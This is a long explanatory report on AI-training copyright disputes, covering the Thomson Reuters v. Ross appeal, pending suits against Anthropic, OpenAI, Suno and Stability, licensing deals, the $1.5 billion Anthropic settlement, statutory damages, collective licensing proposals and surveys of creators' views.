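### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeal court to decide whether training an AI system was fair use. It ruled for Thomson Reuters and against Ross Intelligence, which had closed its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit.

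Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross's tool worked. A lawyer typed a question in ordinary language, and the program returned passages from about ten million public court opinions without writing any text of its own. To train it to match passages to questions, Ross hired a company, LegalEase, to prepare roughly 25,000 memos as examples. A typical memo set out one question of law with several extracts from court opinions, and its writer rated how well each extract answered the question, from "great" to "irrelevant".

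The writers based thousands of their questions on headnotes from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, because headnotes made questions easy to frame. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that the writers had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable jury could conclude they hadn't. The appeal judges held that these headnotes were original enough for copyright, since Westlaw's editors had to choose the legal point, the facts to include and the wording.

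On fair use, Ross mainly argued that its customers never saw a headnote. Its lawyer told the judges in June that a ruling against Ross would call into question "the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. The judges accepted that training was an extra step between the copying and the product. But the product helped lawyers find law, as Westlaw does, so they called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

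Ross relied on two groups of earlier cases, and *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why neither helped. Google won the right to scan whole libraries, but its search tool served a different purpose from reading and could send people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted customers to leave Westlaw. Courts have also let software companies copy code when they had no other way to make their programs work with somebody else's. But the judges wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," and Ross could have written its questions from millions of free court opinions.

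The judges slightly favored Ross on the nature of the work, because headnotes are published and mostly factual. Ross also pointed out that it had taken only about 22,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or 0.08%. The judges held that this was still more than it needed and that each headnote is a complete work. The trial judge had sided with Ross on the amount taken, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

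The evidence of market harm was unusually direct. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices and hoped to replace it, and some law firms switched. The trial judge, Bibas (2025), had changed his mind about the case since 2023. He had also counted lost licence fees as harm, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by Ballard Spahr).

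### How far the ruling reaches

The Third Circuit judges said explicitly that they were not deciding a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect their reasoning to come up almost immediately in the pending generative AI cases (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed three differences between the Ross case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's tool did not generate content, headnotes involve little creativity, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel.

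Novels and songs are more creative than headnotes and get stronger protection, which should help other plaintiffs. Ross competed directly with the headnotes' owner, which helps chatbot developers distinguish their cases. A chatbot that people use to fix spreadsheets and translate emails is hard to describe as a replacement for anyone's novel. Suno and Midjourney are closer to Ross's position, because they copied songs and pictures to build services that supply songs and pictures. Developers can also argue that Ross could have used free court opinions instead of the headnotes, but that nobody could train a good language model on court opinions alone.

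The case supports the dilution argument in one respect. The judges found that Ross's copying had harmed Westlaw's market even though its outputs contained only passages from public court opinions, which Thomson Reuters did not own. Developers will therefore struggle in the Third Circuit to argue that copying causes market harm only when an output resembles the original. But the case concerned one product that aimed to replace one rival, whereas a court accepting dilution would have to add up the effects of millions of separate outputs on a whole category of works.

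Rights holders read the decision broadly. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argues that the court's reasoning should worry companies sued over generative AI. The best support for this view is the judges' refusal to treat training as a purpose in itself. If they had accepted that teaching a computer is always a different purpose from reading, watching or listening, nearly every developer would have won on the first fair use factor.

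The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court mishandled merger, and calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect a piece of wording if the idea behind it can be put in only a few ways, since the first person to write it down would otherwise own the idea. Westlaw's editors must state a court's point accurately, in 800 characters where possible, and usually in the court's own language, which leaves them few options. The objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes and other short summaries, but it wouldn't help a developer that copied novels.

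Earlier courts excused copying that no user ever saw, including copying by a plagiarism checker and by Google Books. The legal scholar Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had already complained that Bibas's trial ruling on fair use barely explained why Ross was different. The appeal judges explained it by comparing the purposes of the finished products, so the result depends on how one describes a purpose. Ross and Westlaw look alike if the purpose is to help lawyers find law, but quite different if Ross's purpose was to teach a program to rank passages. Suno's lawyers will say that it copied recordings to learn the patterns of music, and the labels' lawyers will say that it copied them to make music.

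### The fair use decisions still to come

None of the trial judges in these cases sits in the Third Circuit, so they can follow the Ross decision or ignore it.

| Case | Main product at issue | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Music publishers v. Anthropic (California) | A chatbot | Argued in October |
| Newspapers, authors and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft (New York) | A chatbot | Motions filed in September, outside briefs accepted in November |
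| Record labels v. Suno (Massachusetts) | A music generator | Motions due by 22 June 2027 |
| Artists v. Stability AI and others (California) | Image generators | Hearing on 29 September 2027 |

The publishers' case against Anthropic may be decided first. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule, without a trial, that training Claude on the lyrics of 499 songs and reproducing them in its answers were infringement and not fair use (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling in April, arguing that it had trained on the lyrics along with billions of other works and that users cause any lyrics that come out (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

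Anthropic had said that it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers argued in August that a company that doesn't need a work can't justify copying it (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026)). Anthropic replied on 8 September that it needed essentially all the text on the public web and had collected lyrics as a by-product, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

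Three weeks later, the Ross decision included a sentence about ease and necessity that helps the publishers. Anthropic can still argue that it needed the whole collection, even if it could have done without any particular page. That reasonably describes how language models are built, but the same argument would excuse copying almost anything, and a judge may not want to accept it.

Judge Lee heard arguments on 21 October. They partly concerned the publishers' claim that Claude can produce work that competes with theirs, and she did not rule that day (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026)). At a second hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360 reported.

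The labels raised dilution from the start of the Suno case, warning in their June 2024 complaint that generated music would drown out real recordings. Suno has an argument that no text or image company has. Congress chose to let anyone sell a soundalike recording, so Suno can say that competition from soundalikes is legal and can't also count as a legal harm. The labels' best answer is that permission to imitate recordings doesn't settle whether someone may copy tens of millions of them to do it.

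Judge Stein's decision in the OpenAI cases will go to the Second Circuit, the court that ruled against Texaco. News publishers who already sell licences to AI companies should find it easier to claim lost fees in that court than the authors did before Judge Chhabria.

### Commissions for illustrators and writers

A plaintiff who pleads dilution has to show how many buyers have switched to generated work and how much of that switching depends on the copying. Economists have mostly studied the first question, and their best data come from freelance websites.

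Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, examined about 1.4 million job advertisements posted on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared advertisements for work that generative AI does easily with advertisements for work that it did badly at the time. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, advertisements for writing had fallen by about 30% relative to the comparison group. After image generators became popular, advertisements for graphic design fell by about 18% and for 3D modelling by about 16%.

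Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed individual freelancers on another platform, Upwork, and found smaller effects. Writers and editors got about 2% fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT was released and earned about 5% less. Designers and illustrators got about 4% fewer jobs a month after image generators were released and earned about 9% less. Experienced freelancers with good reviews did no better than the rest. The two studies measure different things, and clients can post far fewer advertisements while the freelancers who remain keep most of their work.

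This is the strongest evidence that generators replace paid creative work, but it fits the fair use test badly, because courts consider the effect on the market for the copyrighted work. When a client generates a logo instead of hiring an illustrator, the illustrator loses a job, but her existing drawings may be worth as much as before. Much of the lost writing work was also product descriptions and marketing copy, which the novelists suing Meta and OpenAI don't sell.

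In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. About 800 members replied, and those who had lost work were probably more likely to answer.

### Stock images and streamed music

Stock agencies sell existing pictures, so losses there do fall on copyrighted works. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, the economists Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied an online image marketplace that began to accept generated pictures. Many more pictures went on sale, and buyers got more variety. Sellers who didn't use AI lost business, and some left. In spring 2025 Robert Kneschke, the photographer who had sued LAION, reported that nearly half the images in Adobe's stock library were labelled as AI-generated. Their share of sales may differ, and Adobe doesn't publish it.

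The French music streaming service Deezer scans uploads for signs of generators such as Suno and Udio. In November 2025 it was receiving about 50,000 fully generated tracks a day, 34% of all new uploads, but those tracks drew only about 0.5% of streams. Deezer judged up to 70% of those streams fraudulent, meaning that someone had set up bots to play the tracks and collect royalties.

Dilution on a streaming service can be calculated, because most services pool subscription money and divide it largely by share of streams. Every genuine play of a generated track therefore reduces what everyone else receives. The effect is small so far. If 0.5% of streams go to generated tracks and Deezer removes 70% of those as fraud, the rest come to about 0.15%, or 15 cents in every €100 of royalties.

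Deezer also leaves generated tracks out of its automatic recommendations, so a service that promoted them might see them take a larger share. Listeners are unlikely to screen them out by ear. In a survey Deezer commissioned from the pollster Ipsos, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks and tried to say which were fully generated. Of these, 97% got at least one wrong.

### News and books

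News sites are losing visits, mainly to AI that retrieves and summarises their articles. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of visits. Google disputed the method. The comparison is also imperfect because summaries appear more often for long questions that a short answer can satisfy.

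These figures help a newspaper suing over summaries of today's articles much more than one suing over training, because a model that had never trained on a newspaper could still fetch its articles and summarise them.

The most relevant study for books is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), which Tuhin Chakrabarty, the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon designed with the market factor in mind. Graduates and students of leading creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and AI models wrote passages to the same instructions. Then 159 readers, some with the same training, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written which.

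When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratios for the AI's writing were 0.16 for style and 0.13 for overall quality, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the ratios rose to 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, both in the AI's favor. The fine-tuning and writing cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers estimated was 99.7% less than a professional writer would charge for the same amount of text.

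The study is valuable because it compares a model before and after it learned from a particular author's books, so it measures what that copying added, which most economic studies can't do. It doesn't show that anyone would buy the model's writing, and holding a reader's interest for 450 words is much easier than doing so for 300 pages. Fine-tuning on one writer also differs from the ordinary training that authors are suing over, which uses millions of books. The result is most useful as evidence against someone who sells a tool tuned to a named author.

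Nobody knows how many generated books people buy. Since September 2023, Amazon has limited its self-publishing customers to three new titles a day, which suggests that some were publishing more.

### Film, video and speech

There is very little evidence about video. Demirci and colleagues put video and audio services in their comparison group, as work that ChatGPT couldn't do, so their study can't detect any loss there. Most of the evidence is forecasts that creators' organisations paid for. CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives for the Animation Guild and other groups, and estimated in January 2024 that generative AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. CISAC, the international federation of collecting societies, forecast in December 2024 that people who make film and television would have 21% of their income at risk by 2028. Both forecasts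 depend on guesses about how fast studios will adopt the technology, and neither measures actual lost sales.

The effect of generated works on the market for originals would be difficult to measure now. Hollywood has been producing less since 2023, partly because of two strikes, spending cuts by streaming companies and tax breaks that draw productions abroad. YouTube creators compete with generated clips for viewers' time, but YouTube hasn't published figures showing whether creators are losing views to the clips.

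There is hardly any data on market substitution for speech either. Bloomberg counted more than 40,000 audiobooks with synthetic narration on Amazon's Audible in May 2024, but many were self-published titles whose authors might never have paid a narrator. A voice actor whose clone is on sale doesn't need market-wide figures, because her claim rests on her own identity. The YouTube creators suing over the circumvention of technical protections don't need them either, unless a judge decides that fair use is a defence to circumvention.

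## Licences: who can agree, and who is paid

A developer that wants permission to train on a work has to ask the copyright owner, who often isn't the person who made it. Songwriters usually give a music publisher control of their songs. If an animator is an employee, US law treats the studio as the author of the drawings. A novelist normally keeps the copyright but gives a publisher the exclusive right to publish the book. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the publisher is then the legal owner of that right, while the author is its "beneficial" owner because they receive royalties.

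| Medium | Who can usually license training | Who usually can't | Bargaining position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Labels for recordings; publishers and collecting societies for songs | Signed singers, session musicians, most songwriters | Strong, because a few companies control most hits |
| Film and television | Studios | Directors, writers, animators | Strong for famous characters |
| Online video | The creator | People who only appear in it | Weak, except for the largest channels |
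| News | The publisher | Staff journalists | Strong for big titles only |
| Books | Author and publisher, depending on the contract | Academics who signed over their copyright | Moderate |
| Photographs and illustrations | The photographer or illustrator; agencies for the pictures they sell | Staff photographers | Weak for individuals |
| Speech | The speaker for the voice; the client for the recording | Speakers who signed away both | Weak, except for famous voices |

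Freelance photographers and illustrators are among the most likely to own their work outright, but they have little bargaining power because a developer that one illustrator turns down can train on everyone else's pictures. Universal, by contrast, can license millions of recordings in one deal. Finding and negotiating with thousands of separate owners is also expensive, according to IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright*.

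### Universal, Warner, Udio and Suno

The largest music licences came out of the lawsuits that the labels filed against Udio and Suno in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Universal Music Group (2025) announced an undisclosed "compensatory" payment and licences for both recordings and songs, which it could grant together because it also owns a large music publisher. Udio promised to launch a subscription service trained on licensed music in 2026. Until then, it would keep users' songs inside its own platform. Music Week's *Warner Music Group signs AI licensing agreement with Udio* reports that Warner made a similar agreement in November, also covering both recordings and songs.

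Days later Warner settled with Suno, which had just raised money at a valuation of $2.45 billion. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*, Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and withdraw its existing ones, and only paying customers could download songs, up to a monthly limit. The deal promises artists and songwriters control over the use of their names, voices and compositions, but it doesn't clearly let a singer stop Warner from supplying her recordings as training data. Boisvert (2026), in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*, reports that when Suno released its licensed model, version 6, on 9 September 2026, neither company disclosed how many songs Warner had supplied or whether artists could opt out. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, reports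 that the labels get paid from the launch, while artists won't be paid until the release of a product that doesn't exist yet.

Suno says version 6 contains no data from Universal or Sony. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that, besides licensed music, Suno used records of which of two generated songs its users preferred. According to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026), the two labels argue in their second suit that Suno found a roundabout way to train the new models on unlicensed music. The preference records do link version 6 to the older models, since users were presumably choosing between songs those models made.

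### The session musicians' suit

The American Federation of Musicians, a union for instrumentalists, sued Universal and Warner in New York on 5 June 2026. Its members play on the labels' recordings but don't own them. The union says the labels licensed those recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the players or naming the recordings.

The case depends on Article 21 of the union's contract with the labels, which the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) quotes. If a label uses a recording made since 1954 for a purpose the contract doesn't cover, it has to notify the union and pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had originally made the recording for that purpose, under whatever union agreement covers such work. For some uses, such as video games, the contract sets a percentage of licensing revenue instead.

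In August the labels asked the judge to dismiss the case. They argue that Article 21 sets no rate for AI, so the union should negotiate one rather than sue (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*). The missing rate is a reasonable objection to awarding a particular sum, because a musician can't easily point to a pay scale for sessions recorded to train a model, but it is a poor answer to the complaint about notice. A label can list the recordings it licensed without knowing the price.

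The union also quotes the labels' 2024 complaints, in which they warned that generated music would "dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists". The quotation is effective rhetoric, but the judge has to interpret the contract. He was still considering the labels' motion in mid-September. If he denies it, the union may get to see the confidential licences.

### GEMA's price for songs

GEMA, the German society that won the Munich cases, proposed a licence for music generators in September 2024, before it sued. Developers would pay 30% of their net income, subject to a minimum, plus a share of whatever the generated songs earn later, for example as background music. The licence would cover melodies and lyrics but not recordings, so developers would also need licences from record labels.

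The licence appeals to developers because one contract covers the songs of around 100,000 members and, through sister societies, many foreign writers, but the price is a problem. Streaming services typically pay around 15% of revenue for songs and more than half for recordings. If the labels asked a generator for a similar multiple of GEMA's rate, the generator would have no revenue left. GEMA can answer that a generator competes with its members' songs, while a streaming service sells them.

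The Swedish society STIM began offering an AI licence in September 2025. How much songwriters earn from either scheme will depend on whether large developers sign, and a court order like the one against Suno gives them a reason to sign.

### Disney and OpenAI

In December 2025 Disney agreed to let users of OpenAI's Sora video generator make clips with more than 200 of its characters. The three-year licence excluded actors' faces and voices, which Disney would have needed the actors' permission to include. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

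Disney planned to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, a figure that news reports often mistakenly give as the value of the licence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) explains that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, with no cash licence fee. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the partnership ended with it. Mathur's *Disney stomps on OpenAI deal after Sora shutdown* (2026) reports that Disney said it would keep working with AI platforms, and also mentions a backlash among creative workers. The artists who designed the characters had no vote on the licence and no automatic share in the warrants.

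### News, books and stock pictures

News publishers were among the first to sell licences. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's products. Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Staff journalists don't own their articles, so any share they get of this money depends on their employer's goodwill or their union. The French newspaper *Le Monde* gives its journalists a quarter of its AI income.

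Book publishers differ on whether they ask authors before licensing their work for AI training. In November 2024 HarperCollins asked some non-fiction authors to agree to a three-year training licence for $5,000 a title, half of which would go to the author, and left out anyone who declined. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its catalogue that year for an initial $10 million without asking its authors, many of whom learned of it from the news.

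Photographers who sell through an agency can get a small share of the money from AI training. Shutterstock, which earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, pays contributors according to how many of their pictures are in the collections it sells. They can opt out of future sales. Adobe pays an annual bonus for pictures used to train Firefly, based on how many a contributor has uploaded and how well they sell, but contributors can't opt out and still sell there. Neither scheme pays photographers who post only on their own websites.

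### The Anthropic settlement

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the only one so far to pay large numbers of individual creators. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Judge Alsup, approved it on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of what each title earns:

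| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named authors | −$45,000 |
| Left for claimants | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per title, for 440,490 titles | $3,127 |

The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million. Owners claimed 91% of the 482,460 eligible titles, compared with about 10% in a typical class action, so little unclaimed money was left to share out. Anthropic is paying in instalments, and the first payments, of $2,203.56 a title, were due in the week of 23 November. Its stock market flotation that month brought forward the date for the rest.

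A title qualified only if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two shadow libraries, it had a standard book number, and somebody had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. The money then goes to whoever holds the rights:

- Self-published authors, and those who have got their rights back, receive everything.
- Authors of trade and university press books split it equally with the publisher, unless either side shows that the contract says otherwise.
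- Authors of textbooks have no default split and must rely on their contracts.

The settlement's default is an even split, so an author whose publisher still holds the rights gets about $1,560 a title. Lawyers chose this default because nobody could review every contract. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement and would collect roughly $21 million from its half. Many authors resent the split because they think the piracy hurt them most. Publishers can reply that they held the right to sell copies, and that contracts often split the proceeds of copyright suits equally.

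Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) describes authors who opened the claims portal and found publishers asking for shares they weren't entitled to. A court-appointed special master will decide disputes that authors and publishers can't settle. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* records the objection that authors can't judge whether the settlement is fair without knowing what separate licences their publishers may have sold to Anthropic.

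The Anthropic settlement pays authors for past copying and, unlike a HarperCollins-style licence, does not permit future use. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that authors gave up only claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over outputs or future copying. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it says that none of them were in the training data for its commercial models.

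### Why statutory damages push companies to settle

An ordinary damages claim requires proof of what the copying cost the owner, which might be almost nothing for one book in a huge training set. US law lets some owners choose statutory damages instead, which require no proof of loss. A judge or jury then awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total depends on the number of works infringed rather than the number of copies made, and developers copy a great many works.

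| Case | Works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, eligible titles | 482,460 | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72.4 billion |
| Suno, second labels' suit | 60,202 | $45 million | $1.8 billion | $9.0 billion |

Anthropic faced a trial in December 2025 after Alsup refused to excuse its pirated library. A 2% chance of the highest award would have meant an expected cost of $1.45 billion, nearly the price of the settlement. Some authors objected that $3,000 per work was tiny beside the $150,000 maximum. Martínez-Olguín answered that it was four times the minimum, which is also the most common award, and that a multibillion-dollar verdict could have been risky for the authors too, because courts limit enormous total awards.

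Suno has less reason to settle yet, because no American judge has ruled on its fair use defence. It might also argue that all the songs on an album count as one work, to reduce the total number of works. That argument is more likely to succeed in New York than in Massachusetts, where the appeal court considers whether each part has economic value of its own. Most songs are sold and streamed individually, so the labels should win that point. The top figure of $9 billion is more than three times investors' valuation of Suno in November 2025, so Suno would have a strong incentive to settle if its defence started to look weak.

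Owners get statutory damages only if they registered the work before the copying began or within three months of publication. Otherwise they have to prove their actual loss or the developer's resulting profit, and they can't recover their lawyers' fees. In 2024 the photo site Photobucket told Reuters that AI companies were discussing prices of five cents to a dollar a picture. At a dollar each, a photographer with 1,000 unregistered pictures might recover $1,000, less than a lawyer would charge for a week's work. If she had registered them in time, the minimum would be $750,000. Registering a group of up to 750 published photographs costs only $55, but registering now doesn't help with copying that began earlier.

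This is why the Anthropic settlement left out unregistered books, even if Anthropic had downloaded them from the same libraries. Some authors lost their share because their publisher had failed to register the book. Macmillan has offered to compensate its affected authors, and the Authors Guild says others may be able to sue for breach if their contracts required the publisher to register.

Most European countries have no statutory minimum, so owners there rely on collecting societies and court orders. GEMA could threaten to exclude Suno from the German market, which a single songwriter claiming the ordinary licence fee for one tune could not have done.

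### Collective and compulsory licensing

Proposals for paying owners in bulk differ mainly in whether an owner can refuse.

| Arrangement | How it works | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | A society licenses its members' works | Yes, by not joining |
| Extended collective licence | The law lets a representative society license non-members' works too | Yes, by opting out |
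| Compulsory licence | The law lets any developer copy works for a set fee | No |

Voluntary collective licences preserve consent, at least for members who understood what they joined. They suit music, where societies have spent a century recording who wrote which song. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has been developing such a licence for books and journals. The main weakness is that most illustrators and nearly all YouTube creators belong to no society that could license their work for training. In the United States, rivals who fix a price together may also break antitrust law, which is why the two largest American songwriters' societies have operated under court supervision since 1941.

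Extended collective licences come from the Nordic countries, where broadcasters and schools use them to clear large numbers of works at once. They would let AI developers license pictures from scattered photographers, including those they can't find. But a photographer who has never heard of the collecting society would be licensing her pictures by not objecting, so the scheme would have all the defects of opt-out. Spain's culture ministry proposed such a scheme for AI in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after creators objected. The US Copyright Office suggested in May 2025 that the government leave the licensing market alone for now and consider extended licences only where the market fails.

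American law has had a compulsory licence for songs since 1909. Anyone may record a song that has already been released in return for a fixed fee, which in 2025 was 12.7 cents a copy for a song of up to five minutes. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory licence for AI training, with royalties based on developers' revenue. Supporters argue that this guarantees payment to small copyright owners whom nobody would negotiate with, and spares start-ups the large advance fees that OpenAI can afford. They can also argue that, without such a licence, owners in the United States will receive nothing if courts there find training to be fair use.

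The case against a compulsory licence is that creators, such as an illustrator who objects to a machine imitating her, would be paid but could not refuse. Governments would also have to set the price, and might set it low to attract AI companies. The comparison with cover songs is imperfect too, since a songwriter is credited by name and earns more when a cover sells.

Any bulk scheme also has to divide the money, and influence scores aren't yet reliable enough to do it. Equal shares, as in the Anthropic settlement, are simple but pay the same for a bestseller as for an obscure manual. Shares based on existing sales favour people who already sell well, and give nothing to people whose pictures were never for sale. Pictures are the hardest case because there are so many. If an image company with $1 billion in revenue paid GEMA's 30% and divided it equally among the 5.85 billion pictures on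 LAION's list, each picture would earn about five cents, and a photographer with 200 pictures on the list would receive about $10.

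## Why creators in all four media make the same complaints

Even a generous licence answers only part of what creators object to. Paul Fleming, who leads the British performers' union Equity, complained that generated works "compete with the same creatives whose work or likeness they are based on", according to The Stage's *On the brink* (2026). Illustrators, musicians, actors and novelists all tell a longer version of this story:

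- Companies took the work without asking.
- They gave no credit for it.
- They paid nothing.
- They now sell something that competes with the people who made it.

Campaigners shorten the first three to "consent, credit and compensation". *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 to help protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples.

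### What creators tell researchers

Kyi and colleagues interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers for about an hour each. Almost all of them wanted a company to ask before training on their work. All of them wanted payment, though many employees thought their salary covered it while they stayed in the job. They were more protective of personal projects than of work made for an employer.

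The creators disagreed about credit. Some wanted it, while others thought that nobody would recognise their name or that the credit belonged to their employer. A few were afraid of being credited as a source for a model, because they would have no control over what its users made. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group generated images from his work.

The interviews didn't include musicians or performers, but there are larger surveys of most groups:

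- Visual artists: Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 people who earn money from visual art, most of whom had to supply a portfolio or similar proof. Of these, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work.
- Musicians: PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters and composers, surveyed more than 2,600 members, according to Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026).
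- Novelists: Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published British novelists and 74 agents, editors and other publishing people in spring 2025.
- Authors and illustrators: Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025), in *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, report on 419 Australians, who answered in 2024.

For comparison, *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) reports an older survey of 459 artists, conducted between March and September 2023, when image generators were still new to most people. The table also draws on MusicRadar's *It is clear why creators are concerned*, PRS for Music's *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music*, the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* and ArtsHub's *Australian writers join global AI backlash over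 scraped writing*.

| Who answered | Permission | Payment | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| British songwriters and composers | 93% want to decide whether developers use their music | 93% say artists deserve pay for training | 79% worry about competing with generated music |
| British novelists and publishing people | 86% prefer opt-in | 48% of novelists want an industry body to handle licences | 51% of novelists think AI will probably replace their work entirely |
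| Australian authors and illustrators | 91% call use without permission or pay unfair | 79% oppose training on their existing work even for payment | 70% expect AI to threaten future paid work |
| Visual artists, 2025–26 | No figure | No figure | 80% believe they compete with AI |
| Artists, 2023 | No figure | 37% want some form of payment, 51% want none | 62% see a threat to art workers |

The best figures on credit come from a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which pays British writers for photocopying and similar uses. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, 13,574 writers replied. They cared most about payment (96%), then permission (91%) and credit (87%).

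Separate figures for performers and film workers are harder to find, because researchers usually count them within a wider group. Queen Mary University of London surveyed members of several British creative unions and found that freelancers were the most affected and that men's and women's experiences differed. Research on voice actors consists mostly of interviews and collected cases.

### Who ran the surveys

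Many of the most quoted numbers come from organisations lobbying to change the law. In January 2026 Equity and four other British bodies, representing authors, illustrators, musicians and photographers, published a joint report, *Brave New World?*, based on answers from about 10,000 creators. In the report, which the law firm Wiggin summarises, 99% of respondents say that companies have scraped their work without consent. Many of them are probably right, given how much developers collected, but most can't know, because few developers publish their training data.

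People with a loss to report are also more likely to answer surveys. According to the joint report, AI has reduced the earnings of 86% of authors, whereas Collett's figure for novelists was 39%. The two surveys reached different writers, which may account for some of the gap. The Independent Society of Musicians, one of the five bodies, has recruited respondents through open calls, such as one in The Unsigned Guide for a two-minute questionnaire. The introduction to the Association of Illustrators' survey form, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, lists reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation before respondents answer any questions. A survey like that can show that harm exists, but it is a poor guide to how common the harm is.

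Losing jobs to AI also doesn't necessarily mean earning less. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports a survey that a fifth of the Association of Photographers' roughly 3,000 members answered. More than half of respondents had lost work to AI, yet respondents' income had risen 10% in a year.

University samples can also lean toward people with negative views of AI. Jiang and colleagues found most of their artists through social media and told them that the survey was about AI's effects on their work. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. About two thirds of their respondents were LGBTQ+ and a quarter were disabled. An interview study of queer artists, *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), notes that transgender, non-binary and disabled Americans tend to view AI much more negatively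 than others do.

Software companies have the opposite interest. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) covers nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, and puts only 10% of them in its sceptical group. Among illustrators, 42% were excited about AI and 25% were sceptical or opposed, which is hard to reconcile with the 99% who disliked it in Jiang and colleagues' survey. The true share of illustrators who dislike AI probably lies between the two.

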